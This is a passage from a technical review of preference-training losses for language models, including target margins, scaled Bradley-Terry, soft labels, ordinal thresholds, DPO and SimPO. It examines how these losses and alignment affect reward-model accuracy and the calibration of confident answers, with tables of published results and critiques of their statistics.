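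*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides the closest comparison. Annotators compared two answers to each of about 10,000 prompts and had to rate one as slightly better, better or much better than the other. Three to five people rated most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar ratings, then dropped the pairs on which those three still disagreed widely (10%) and the pairs whose average rounded to zero (22%). Each of the 6,766 remaining training pairs had a strength m of 1, 2 or 3.

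Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.1 70B with the plain loss, with m as a target margin, and with a new scaled Bradley-Terry loss:

loss = −m log σ(Δ).

When each pair's loss is weighted by preference strength, a "much better" pair can count as much as three "slightly better" ones, but the score gap that minimizes its loss is the same as under the plain loss.

| RewardBench category | Plain | Margin | Scaled |
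|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.5% | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Chat-Hard | 80.3% | 78.5% | 83.5% |
| Safety | 90.5% | 94.6% | 93.2% |
| Reasoning | 97.9% | 94.8% | 96.0% |
| Average | 91.5% | 91.5% | 92.7% |
| Average, starting from a model that predicts helpfulness ratings | 92.7% | 93.0% | 93.7% |

The scaled loss scored highest from both starting points, but only narrowly. RewardBench has 2,985 pairs, and the sampling error of an average near 92% is roughly 0.6 points. The team also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, from up to four versions at each of three learning rates. The number of options was the same for all three losses, so this doesn't obviously favour one of them, but it makes a lead of about one point less convincing.

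The margin lowered scores on Chat-Hard and Reasoning, the same two categories it lowered for Xie and colleagues, who suspected that noisy margin labels were the cause. The scaled loss used the same ratings and raised the Chat-Hard score by 3.2 points, so the ratings probably didn't cause the margin's drop on Chat-Hard.

Wang and colleagues blame the penalty that a margin puts on pairs the model already ranks correctly. If the gap is 3 in the correct direction, the plain loss is −log σ(3), or 0.05. A margin of 1 raises it to −log σ(2), or 0.13, and a margin of 3 raises it to −log σ(0), or 0.69. They argue that such a high loss could move the model away from a correct prediction.

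Training on the pair itself can't cause this, because training follows the slope of the loss, and the slope of a margin loss always pushes towards a wider gap. Adding 100 to the loss on every pair wouldn't affect training, because the slope would stay the same. The next table gives the loss and the size of its slope for a pair rated "much better".

| Gap Δ | Plain: loss (slope) | Margin, m = 3 | Scaled, m = 3 |
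|---|---|---|---|
| 3, correct | 0.05 (0.05) | 0.69 (0.50) | 0.15 (0.14) |
| 1, correct | 0.31 (0.27) | 2.13 (0.88) | 0.94 (0.81) |
| −3, wrong | 3.05 (0.95) | 6.00 (1.00) | 9.15 (2.86) |

A weaker version of the argument still holds. Under the plain and scaled losses, the badly wrong pair influences the model's updates about 20 times as strongly as the safely correct one, but only twice as strongly under the margin loss. Since all pairs share the model's parameters, widening gaps that are already correct could interfere with correcting pairs that are still wrong. The training run was also short, with one pass in batches of 128 giving only about 53 updates. Counting how many correctly ranked pairs become incorrectly ranked later in training under each loss would test this directly, but Wang and colleagues don't report this count.

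The advantage of weights over margins replicated on one benchmark but not on another. Afsharrad and colleagues trained three smaller models on each of two rated data sets, HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3. On RewardBench, the scaled loss scored higher than the margin loss in five of the six cases. On RM-Bench, which tests sensitivity to subtle errors and bias towards style, the margin loss scored higher in four of the six.

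Wang and colleagues also built DPO versions of the three losses and concluded that the scaled one performs best. It narrowly came first on two of their three chat benchmarks. On the third, AlpacaEval 2, the length-controlled win rates were 40.4% for plain DPO, 41.1% for the margin version and 41.0% for the scaled version, each with a standard error of about 1.7 points. Their choice of β helps explain why the results are so close. They used β = 0.001 for the margin version, so a margin of 3 requires a shift of 3,000 nats in the log-odds of the two answers. A policy that moves by 100 nats has a reward gap of only 0.1. The margin then works almost like a fixed weight of 0.73 for "slightly better" pairs and 0.95 for "much better" ones, a much smaller contrast than 1 to 3.

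Some methods still weight the loss by preference strength. *AdaJudge* (2026) multiplies each pair's loss by a factor based on the square root of the preference's magnitude, which shrinks the differences between ratings. The "margin" in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* is also a weight, so its results are evidence about scaled Bradley-Terry, not target margins. On a role-playing test of 500 questions, this weight raised the overall score from 63.5% to 64.2% with role-play training data alone, and from 66.3% to 67.9% with general data added.

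### Losses that ignore the ratings

*Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared eight losses on one model, Gemma 2 27B, and one set of about 80,000 preference pairs. None of the losses used ratings, so the comparison isolates the effect of the loss's shape.

| Loss | What it does | RewardBench average |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | 93.8% |
| Temperature | Divides the gap by a constant first | 93.7% |
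| Focal | Shrinks the loss on pairs the model already ranks well | 93.6% |
| Focal with penalty | Adds a term meant to discourage near-ties | 93.4% |
| Hinge | Stops pushing at one fixed margin | 93.3% |
| Tempered log | Changes the curvature of the logarithm | 92.9% |
| Squared, with a margin | Pulls every gap to one target | 92.3% |
| Cross-entropy | Judges each answer separately | 87.6% |

The temperature row helps show how noisy the scores are. A model can cancel the temperature by multiplying all its scores by the same constant, so this loss and the plain one have the same best rankings, but their Chat scores were 94.3% and 95.8%. If a change that makes no difference in principle can move a category by 1.5 points, the top five losses are effectively tied. Liu and colleagues' claim that the plain loss consistently outperforms the alternatives is too strong for a lead of 0.1 to 0.5 points.

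The two lowest scores are more likely to reflect the losses themselves. Cross-entropy requires a positive score for the preferred answer and a negative one for the rejected answer, even if both are good. Its Chat accuracy fell to 74.9%. The squared loss penalises a clear win if it exceeds the target.

The focal result also weakens Wang and colleagues' explanation of why the margin performed poorly. If effort on pairs the model already ranks correctly were harmful, a loss that nearly eliminates that effort should help. At a gap of 3, a focal loss with an exponent of 2 is about 0.0001, compared with 0.05 for the plain loss, yet the focal model was no more accurate overall. The comparison doesn't include −log σ(Δ − m), though, so it doesn't show how that loss behaves. Liu and colleagues designed several of these losses to widen the gap between answers, but they published only accuracies.

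### Ratings as target probabilities

Margin Matching Preference Optimization turns quality scores into soft labels. If the scaling constant is 0.5, two answers with scores of 8 and 6 get a target of σ(1), or 73%. Kim and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it with GPT-4's scores in UltraFeedback and with people's net votes on Reddit replies in the SHP data set.

The main test was MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 rates a model's answers from 1 to 10.

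| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | Margin Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The benefit is small on UltraFeedback and large on the Reddit votes, where plain DPO made the 7B model worse. Votes are a noisy measure of quality, and plain DPO treats a reply that won by one vote the same as one that won by hundreds.

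Kim and colleagues also ran a control that the Llama 2 ablation lacked. Conservative DPO softens every label by the same amount, so it has the finite target but doesn't use the ratings. On Gemma 7B with UltraFeedback, it scored 7.12, below plain DPO. Dropping the pairs with small score differences gave scores between 6.93 and 7.07. The gain therefore seems to require the information in the ratings, not just a restraint on the gaps. However, the gain over plain DPO is only 0.13 points, and they didn't test a target margin on the same ratings.

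Their calibration results are more relevant to overconfidence. They compared σ(Δ) with accuracy on a part of RewardBench drawn from earlier human preference data. The 7B DPO model was overconfident at some levels of confidence and underconfident at others, and the Margin Matching model had a much lower ECE. Dividing every gap by one number couldn't have fully corrected errors in both directions. But the Margin Matching model was also more accurate on these pairs, at 67.7% against 58.3%. If a model's average confidence stayed at 75%, that improvement alone would reduce its excess confidence from 17 points to 7. So some of the reduction in ECE may come from better rankings rather than smaller gaps.

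DPO's average gap on held-out pairs rose gradually for two passes over the data and then jumped in the third, while its MT-Bench score fell. The Margin Matching model's gap stayed moderate and its score rose. This matches the theory, in which the best gap is finite for a soft label but not for a single hard label.

Kim and colleagues also trained separate reward models and used them to choose the best of n answers. The answers chosen by models trained on soft labels kept improving as n increased, but with hard labels, quality peaked at n = 64 and, for the 2B model, dropped slightly by n = 256.

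Afsharrad and colleagues assigned a fixed probability to each grade, and their soft-label models were on average less accurate than those trained with the other three main methods. Kim and colleagues tuned their scaling constant on validation data, so the choice of probabilities may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Soft labels also depend on hand-set numbers, and poor choices can reduce accuracy.

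### Learned thresholds

Ordinal regression avoids hand-set numbers by learning where one grade ends and the next begins. In the version that Afsharrad and colleagues recommend, the model learns three positive thresholds along with its scores, and the negatives of those thresholds are used below zero. For example, a score difference that falls between the first and second positive thresholds means "slightly better". A difference near zero means a tie, so the model can also train on tied pairs, which margin and weighted losses don't naturally accommodate.

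The next table averages their published scores over the three models and two data sets.

| Loss | RewardBench | Best of all methods in | RM-Bench | Best of all methods in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 75.4% | 0 of 6 | 62.8% | 1 of 6 |
| Scaled | 76.8% | 2 of 6 | 62.0% | 0 of 6 |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 1 of 6 | 59.9% | 0 of 6 |
| Ordinal, mirrored thresholds | 78.5% | 3 of 6 | 63.8% | 4 of 6 |

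The ordinal loss has the best averages, but learned thresholds alone don't explain its lead. Two other ordinal versions without the mirroring averaged about 75% on RewardBench, no better than the margin loss. Each result comes from a single random seed.

Afsharrad and colleagues moved some of the ratings up or down by one level at random. The RewardBench average was 84.3% with clean ratings, 80.8% with three quarters of them moved, and 84.6% with all of them moved. Moving the last quarter is unlikely to have helped, so swings of three or four points between runs seem normal. Most of the leads in the table are smaller than that. Afsharrad and colleagues interpret the result as robustness, because the learned thresholds absorb the errors. It also suggests that these benchmarks barely depend on exact ratings, because moving "better" to "slightly better" changes the strength of a preference but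 not which response is preferred.

They did test strength directly, by having each model predict the ratings of 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs on a seven-level scale, from one response being "much better" to the other being "much better". The older losses have no thresholds, so the team froze the trained model and fitted thresholds to its gaps afterwards. The last row of the table is a new calculation of how someone who always answers "tie" would score, assuming that the test pairs have the same mix of ratings as HelpSteer2 as a whole.

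| Method | Average error, in levels | Exactly right | Within one level | Within two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Margin | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Soft label | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Ordinal | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Always "tie" | about 1.4 | 22% | 55% | 83% |

The ordinal model clearly learned something about strength. Its 72.5% within one level is well above the 55% available from guessing. (The paper's headline figure of 85% comes from validation pairs in HelpSteer3.)

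The other three did worse than a constant guess on every measure. Thresholds fitted to representative gaps should at least match that guess, so these results are not a safe basis for conclusions about margins. Overfitting is the likely cause. Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the thresholds on the training pairs after five passes over the data, and Wang and colleagues had found that more than one pass over their version of this data caused overfitting. The margin model placed 77.8% of training pairs within one level but only 48.7% of test pairs. Fitting the thresholds on held-out pairs would show how much information about preference strength the margin scores contain. Until someone does that, the claim that later calibration can't recover this information is unproven.

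Unlike the other methods, the ordinal models penalize large thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues trained them on HelpSteer3 with and without this penalty. Without it, the thresholds kept growing throughout training, and the scores of preferred and rejected answers on held-out pairs kept moving apart. With the penalty, the scores settled at around 0 to 2 for preferred answers and −1 to −2 for rejected ones.

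Afsharrad and colleagues' most striking result about confidence comes from RewardBench, where the plain model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 3.8 in the wrong direction and some gaps as large as 20. The ordinal model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, with an average gap of 0.5. Under the plain sigmoid, these average gaps correspond to 98% and 62% confidence in the wrong answer. But dividing all the plain model's scores by 7.6 would also bring its average gap down to 0.5, without changing any rankings. The smaller gap therefore doesn't show better calibration without either the gaps on correctly ranked pairs or an expected calibration error after rescaling, and Afsharrad and colleagues report neither.

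### A probability for every score

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* replaces the single score with a distribution over grades. The model is prompted to grade an answer from 1 to 9, and its next-token probabilities for the nine digits form the distribution. The probability that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a grade drawn for A exceeds one drawn for B. Suppose A gets an 8 with probability 0.7 and a 7 otherwise, while B gets a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 6 otherwise. A wins with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.82, and the remaining 0.18 is the probability of a tie. Training maximises the logarithm of the winning probability, and the reward is the average grade.

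A model that scores responses on a fixed scale can still become overconfident. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 100% confidence that A is better than B requires an infinite gap between their rewards. Here, the model can reach 100% confidence by putting all its probability on a score of 8 for A and 7 for B. For a pair with only one label, the loss therefore pushes the model towards certainty, as the plain loss does. If many people vote on the same pair, the model can learn the exact share who prefer A. For example, it can represent a 60–40 split by giving A a 9 with probability 0.6 and a 1 otherwise, and always giving B a 5.

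A further step, region flooding tuning, uses labels of good, normal or bad for each answer and trains the model to place its probability in the matching third of the scale. On the role-playing test, the basic method scored 64.3%, the tuned version 65.4% and the weighted Bradley-Terry loss 64.2%. With general data added, the scores were 68.1%, 70.2% and 67.9%. The fairest comparison is between the tuned version and the weighted loss, since both use the quality labels. The tuned version scored 1.2 points higher without the general data and 2.3 points higher with it.

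The ECE improvements are much larger. On RewardBench, ECE was 26.7% for the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, 10.6% for the basic method and 5.2% after region tuning. Because the original model had no reward training, the comparison doesn't show whether this method improves calibration more than a Bradley-Terry loss would. The test also concerns whether an answer is good, normal or bad. A model could be well calibrated on that question and still misjudge how many people prefer one good answer to another.

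### Measuring strength or only the winner

| Comparison | Includes a target margin? | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, reward models and DPO | Yes, from ratings | Who wins, and chat quality |
| Liu and colleagues | Only in hinge and squared losses | Who wins |
| Kim and colleagues | No | Who wins, chat quality, ECE and the growth of gaps |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, benchmarks | Yes, from ratings | Who wins |
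| Afsharrad and colleagues, rating prediction | Yes, from ratings | Strength |
| Afsharrad and colleagues, wrongly ranked pairs | No | Size of gaps, without rescaling |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, role-play | No, a weight | Which answers are best and worst |
| *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, ECE | No | Confidence in an answer's quality level |

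Only the rating-prediction test both includes a target margin and measures preference strength. Its margin model did worse than a constant guess, for reasons that may have little to do with the margin. A developer who wants scores that express strength has more reason to try soft labels or an ordinal loss, since both can set a finite target for the gap between a pair's scores. It is still unknown how much better calibrated those scores would be than scores from a margin model with properly converted gaps.

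## Measurements of overconfident answers before and after alignment

Several teams have measured, before and after preference training, the false claims that chat models present as certain. Almost all of these teams used losses without a target margin, so their results mainly show how much overconfidence appears without one.

### Five base models and their chat versions

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang and colleagues compared five base models, which have only learned to continue text, with the chat models built from them. Each model answered 22,267 factual questions. Of these, 12,509 came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and places, and the rest from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. A confident error is a wrong answer whose tokens have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.95.

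| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, chat | Share of confident answers that are wrong, base | Same share, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 3.9% | 24.8% | 0.097 | 0.378 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 2.6% | 25.6% | 0.042 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 2.6% | 10.7% | 0.018 | 0.262 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.017 | 0.264 |
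| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 3.7% | 23.5% | 0.066 | 0.371 |

The chat models gave 10 to 35 times as many confident wrong answers as the base models. This somewhat overstates the change, because they also gave about two to four times as many confident right answers. A fairer measure is the share of confident answers that are wrong, which this report calculates from the paper's counts. In a calibrated model, that share should be at most 5%. All five base models are within that limit, but all five chat models exceed it by a factor of two to five.

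Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and agreed that 493 were real mistakes, so faulty marking doesn't explain the result. The errors also often recurred. When the team sampled new answers at a temperature of 0.7, the Mistral chat model repeated the same wrong name about 68% of the time, so asking again would often fail to expose the mistake.

Every version of the results shows a large increase in confident errors after alignment, but the multiples of 10 to 35 shouldn't be taken literally because the figures are inconsistent. The Qwen3 8B chat model has 1,768 confident errors in the main results and 924 in two other tables. Accuracy falls by 8 to 11 points after alignment in the main results, but a breakdown by question set implies that Mistral's accuracy rose from about 36% to 48%.

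### The effect of the chat format

Chat models normally receive a question inside a template, a fixed wrapper of special markers and instructions. Huang and colleagues also gave three chat models the questions without a template, to check whether the models sounded sure mainly because of the template rather than their training.

| Model | Base | Chat model with template | Chat model without template | Share of the rise that remains |
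|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 51% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 15% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 34% |

They conclude that changes to the model's weights account for the "vast majority" of the increase. This is inconsistent with their own counts, in which removing the template eliminated about half of the rise for Mistral and most of it for the other two models.

However, the prompts in this control differed. The base models received an instruction and two solved examples before each question, while the chat models without a template received only the question. The examples teach a model to reply with a bare name. Without them, a chat model might start a full sentence, which could lower its measured confidence and hide some of the effect of training. Even so, these chat models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so the weights clearly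 contribute to the overconfidence.

### Which stage of training adds the errors

A finished chat model has been through several kinds of training, and companies often don't publish the details. The Tülu 3 models are more useful for before-and-after comparisons because their developers released a version after every stage. The first stage, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate example answers. The second is DPO, and the third is reinforcement learning in which software checks whether each answer is correct.

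| Stage | Confident errors | Share of confident answers that are wrong | Logit margin at the first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (Llama 3.1 8B) | 63 | 4% | 1.26 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 8% | 1.47 |
| DPO | 621 | 12% | 1.78 |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 13% | 2.02 |

DPO added 363 confident errors, a little under half of the total increase, and the other two stages added the rest. The last stage doesn't use preference pairs, so a target margin between two answers can't have caused the errors that stage added.

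In a second series, based on Mistral 7B, the base model made 186 confident errors, compared with 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The drop after fine-tuning is an artefact of answer length. The fine-tuned model answered in sentences of about 12 tokens instead of 3, and few sentences reach the threshold mean probability of 0.95, because several filler words are often plausible even when the model is confident of the answer. With the threshold at 0.80, the fine-tuned model made slightly more confident errors than the base model.

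Huang and colleagues therefore prefer to measure the first token, which they treat as the point where the model commits to an answer. But a model that replies in sentences may start with "The", in which case the first token is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the fact. The Tülu answers stayed at about three tokens throughout, so that series is the better evidence.

The team also tracked the logit margin through the layers of the network. On confident errors, it stayed near zero until the last 15% of the layers and then rose above 4. The rise doesn't show that alignment was the cause, because the team selected only answers that ended up with high confidence. A first token with a probability of 0.95 is at least 19 times as likely as the runner-up, so its logit margin must be at least 2.9. The margin followed nearly the same path on confident correct answers, in both the base model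 and the chat model.

### Ten epochs of DPO

In a longer experiment that isolated preference training, Huang and colleagues trained the Mistral chat model with DPO on 3,000 pairs from UltraFeedback for ten epochs, or passes over the data. The model made 1,615 confident errors before this training. A second run added a ceiling on the reward gap.

| Epoch | DPO: confident errors | Logit margin | Accuracy | ECE | With ceiling: confident errors | Logit margin | Accuracy | ECE |
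|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 3.61 | 47.6% | 0.282 | 1,591 | 3.60 | 47.6% | 0.279 |
| 3 | 1,890 | 3.92 | 46.8% | 0.324 | 1,612 | 3.71 | 47.5% | 0.291 |
| 5 | 2,045 | 4.12 | 45.8% | 0.354 | 1,610 | 3.74 | 47.5% | 0.298 |
| 8 | 2,409 | 4.38 | 43.8% | 0.391 | 1,559 | 3.78 | 47.6% | 0.332 |
| 10 | 2,137 | 4.51 | 42.9% | 0.410 | 1,480 | 3.77 | 47.6% | 0.363 |

One epoch of plain DPO, which has no target margin, added 15 confident errors, or 1%. By the eighth epoch, the increase was 49%. Preference training can therefore make a model overconfident without a target margin if it runs long enough on pairs with one label each. This is expected, because the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens.

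Part of the rise in ECE comes from lost accuracy. If confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy. On that assumption, plain DPO raised the model's average confidence from about 76% to 84% over the ten epochs, which accounts for 8 points of the 13-point rise in ECE. The fall in accuracy accounts for the other 5.

The paper's theoretical explanation is incomplete. According to its theorem, DPO drives the logit margin towards infinity on preference pairs about facts that the reference policy doesn't know. But the margin can widen just because the rejected answer becomes less likely, which is also the objection to the paper's SimPO argument. In addition, a check for overlapping text found only one match between the test questions and the training data. The extra errors must therefore come from the way training on ordinary chat answers affects answers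 to unrelated factual questions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

### A ceiling is the opposite of a target margin

The ceiling stops training on a pair once its reward gap reaches

M_max = M₀ · exp(−c · H / ln V),

where H is the entropy of the reference policy's first-token prediction and V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. (The paper writes c as γ, but it has nothing to do with SimPO's γ.) With the main settings of M₀ = 3.8 and c = 1, a prompt on which the reference policy is certain has a ceiling of 3.8. For Mistral's vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, an entropy of 3 nats lowers the ceiling to 2.85.

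At a gap of 3.8, the plain loss still gives a pair a gradient weight of 0.02. The ceiling reduces that weight to zero, a target margin of 1 raises it to 0.06, and a target margin of 3 raises it to 0.31.

The paper's headline result is 35.3% fewer confident errors than plain DPO after eight epochs. After one epoch, the reduction was 2.4%, or 39 errors. The one-epoch figure is more relevant to common practice, since many developers train on preference pairs for only about one epoch. It may also be partly noise, because two of the paper's tables differ by 11 errors for what appears to be the same one-epoch DPO set-up.

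ECE also rose with the ceiling, from 0.279 to 0.363, while accuracy stayed at 47.6%. By the same arithmetic as before, average confidence reached about 84% by the tenth epoch, the same as without the ceiling. The ceiling seems to have protected accuracy and kept answers from crossing the 0.95 threshold, but it didn't stop confidence from rising overall. The first-token logit margin barely moved during this run, so the model may have become more certain of later tokens, but the paper doesn't break confidence down by token position.

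Adapting the ceiling to the model's uncertainty doesn't seem to matter much. In a pilot on 2,000 questions, models trained with plain DPO made 153 confident errors, those with a fixed ceiling made 142, and those with nine versions of the adaptive ceiling made between 138 and 143. The benefit of a ceiling also varies between models. On a Llama checkpoint, a second epoch raised the number of confident errors from 102 to 132 with plain DPO, but only from 91 to 94 with a ceiling. On Qwen3 8B, DPO caused no runaway growth in logit margins, and the ceiling made no real difference.

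If removing the push to widen large gaps reduces confident errors, strengthening that push with a target margin could plausibly increase them. But a target margin also strengthens the push on pairs with small or negative gaps, which a ceiling does not change.

### SimPO against DPO

In one comparison that includes a target margin, Huang and colleagues trained the same Mistral chat model for one epoch with SimPO at γ = 1.0. The average confidence in the table is a new calculation that again assumes confidence exceeds accuracy in every bin.

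| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence | First-token logit margin | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 | 83.5% | 3.61 | 0.91 |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1% | 0.378 | 84.9% | 3.92 | 0.80 |
| SimPO, γ = 1.0 | 1,687 | 45.4% | 0.390 | 84.4% | 3.80 | 0.99 |
| DPO with ceiling | 1,580 | 47.7% | 0.361 | 83.8% | 3.70 | 0.88 |

(ECE values are comparable only within a table. The ten-epoch experiment gives 0.282 for one epoch of DPO, with nearly the same accuracy and number of confident errors.)

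SimPO has the most confident errors and the highest ECE, and the paper describes it as causing the most severe overconfidence. But it doesn't look like the most confident model. Its average confidence is slightly lower than DPO's, and its first-token predictions are more spread out than they were before training. Its accuracy is 1.7 points below DPO's, which is more than enough to explain an ECE that is 1.2 points higher. SimPO seems to have damaged the model's factual recall without a matching fall in confidence, which is still a calibration problem but a different one from a margin making the model more confident.

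The differences are also small. SimPO and DPO differ by 46 confident errors, and two independent samples of this size would often differ by about 55 by chance. Testing both models on the same questions makes the comparison more precise, but it doesn't remove the randomness of training. Lowering β from 0.20 to 0.05 within DPO had a larger effect, adding 106 confident errors and raising ECE by 1.9 points.

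Even if the difference is real, we can't attribute it to the margin γ, because SimPO also drops DPO's reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens. The team tested one value of γ and didn't report SimPO's β, so we don't know how large a difference in log-probability per token the margin required. The obvious control is SimPO with γ = 0 and everything else unchanged.

The paper's theoretical case against SimPO is also inconclusive. It treats γ/β as the point where the push on a pair ends, but the push continues past that point even without a margin, and the margin strengthens it. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the gradient weight is 0.50 at γ/β (0.5 nats per token), 0.27 at 1 nat and 0.05 at 2 nats. Without the margin, the weights at the same points are 0.27, 0.12 and 0.02.

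No published study appears to vary a target margin and measure expected calibration error or stated confidence. *Calibrated Preference Learning* measures calibration in reward models, but its main figure covers only the ten best-calibrated models, which would leave out any training recipe that seriously harmed calibration.

The missing experiment would take little compute. A team could train a 7B model for one epoch on 3,000 pairs and repeat the run with γ at 0, 0.5, 1 and 1.5, using a fixed β and several random seeds. They should report accuracy and average confidence separately, since ECE mixes the two.

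### Models that check their own answers

Besides token probabilities, a model's judgments of its own answers are a sign of its confidence. Nikazad and Ramanujan (2026), in *Forward versus Backward*, asked a model to solve school mathematics problems and then mark each of its answers PASS or FAIL. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B with plain DPO, one to prefer correct solutions over incorrect ones and the other to prefer correct verdicts. Before training, the model marked 67.8% of its wrong answers FAIL. After training, the two versions did so for 44.7% and 46.3% of theirs.

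These rates come from few wrong answers, as the counts implied by the paper's percentages show.

| Model | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of all answers flagged | Share of all answers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40 of 59 | 39 of 291 | 23% | 17% |
| Trained on solutions | 21 of 47 | 31 of 303 | 15% | 13% |
| Trained on verdicts | 19 of 41 | 9 of 209 | 11% | 16% |

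Each drop is a little over twice its sampling error, so the drops are probably real. Nikazad and Ramanujan interpret them as increased confidence, and the model did accept its own answers more often after training. But before training it had flagged too many, 23% of its answers when only 17% were wrong. After training on solutions, the share it flagged was close to its error rate. Only the version trained on verdicts flagged too few.

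Training on solutions also removed some of the model's errors. If those were the errors it could most easily spot, the remaining ones would be harder to catch. This selection effect can't explain the result for the version trained on verdicts, because its accuracy hardly changed.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared three methods of training Qwen3 4B on the same data. On multiple-choice tasks, they calculated the model's confidence from the probabilities of the allowed answers. On open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No" as its confidence. The last column of the table gives the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random confidence scores would give 0.5.

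| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

The paper's abstract says that DPO degraded the reliability of the model's confidence, yet ECE fell. Xie, Liu and Yao attribute the fall to higher accuracy, but accuracy rose by 3.1 points and ECE fell by 4.6, so accuracy probably doesn't explain the whole fall. The model did become worse at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, but almost all of that decline came from the mathematics problems, one of the seven tasks, where AUROC fell from 0.773 to 0.629. The average across the other six barely changed.

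Two features of the design limit what we can learn from it about alignment. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the design doesn't compare an unaligned model with an aligned one. The training data also included the question about whether an answer was correct, so supervised fine-tuning could teach the right proportion of "Yes" and "No" directly, which ordinary chat data wouldn't do.

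### Confidence stated in words

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, found a more specific way that preference training can produce overconfident language. They took answers from RewardBench, made two copies of each, and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one copy and from 0 to 3 to the other. The models they tested consistently gave the high-confidence copy a higher reward, even when the benchmark labels the answer as rejected. One of the models was Tülu 2 7B, a DPO model that they scored by its implicit reward.

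Any preference loss, with or without a margin term, can teach a model to give overconfident answers if people tend to prefer answers that sound sure. Nobody has compared the size of this bias at different margins.

Chat models trained with DPO or PPO, the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF, also stated higher confidence than the models they started from. When Leng and colleagues asked the models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer, the trained models mostly gave scores near the top, while the starting models used more of the scale.

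Higher stated confidence didn't always mean worse calibration. The paper reports that PPO raised ECE, but in its results for Llama 3 8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 tests. For a Mistral model trained with DPO, it fell in 6 of 12. On mathematics problems where Llama 3 reasoned step by step, PPO raised its accuracy from 55% to 74%, and its ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.26. Those figures imply that its average stated confidence rose only from about 98.5% to 99.6%, so ECE fell because the model answered more problems correctly.

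Leng and colleagues also corrected the bias without changing the shape of the loss. They added pairs made of two copies of an answer that differ only in stated confidence. The high-confidence copy is preferred if the answer is good, and the low-confidence copy is preferred if it is bad. For the DPO model, this reduced ECE on a set of common-sense questions from 0.177 to 0.051 with almost no change in accuracy. Further DPO on the same answers without the confidence scores reduced it only to 0.116.

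The content of the preference pairs can greatly affect the confidence a model states. If the pairs are corrected to prefer low confidence in bad answers, adding a margin might even improve calibration, since it would strengthen that preference.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) extend this idea in *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning*. They stop a model partway through its reasoning and estimate how likely it is to reach the right answer from there. A small network is used to predict this likelihood from the model's internal state. The reward is higher when these predictions differ more between promising and unpromising points in the reasoning. On mathematics benchmarks, ECE was 0.091, compared with 0.130 after training on correct answers alone, and accuracy was nearly the same (61.8% and 62.1%). The method adds a reward to reinforcement learning, so it doesn't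 test a target margin. It does widen a gap in confidence while improving calibration, because the gap separates successful from unsuccessful reasoning.

### Margins in image classifiers

Researchers on image classifiers have used margins to improve calibration, but these margins are ceilings. *The Devil is in the Margin* (2021) adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

λ · Σₖ max(0, highest logit − logit of class k − m).

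The penalty is zero when every logit is within m of the highest one. With logits of 9, 2 and 0 and m = 6, the distances from the highest are 0, 7 and 9. The last two exceed m by 1 and 3, so the penalty is (1 + 3)λ. Several older calibration methods, including label smoothing, in effect push all these distances towards zero, where the classifier would have no information about which class is right. The margin lets the classifier separate the classes by up to m without penalty. With ten classes and every other logit exactly 6 below the highest, the top class has a probability of 97.8%.

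*Calibrating Segmentation Networks with Margin-based Label Smoothing* (2022) applies the same penalty to networks that label the parts of an image. These networks are somewhat closer to language models, which also make many predictions for each input.

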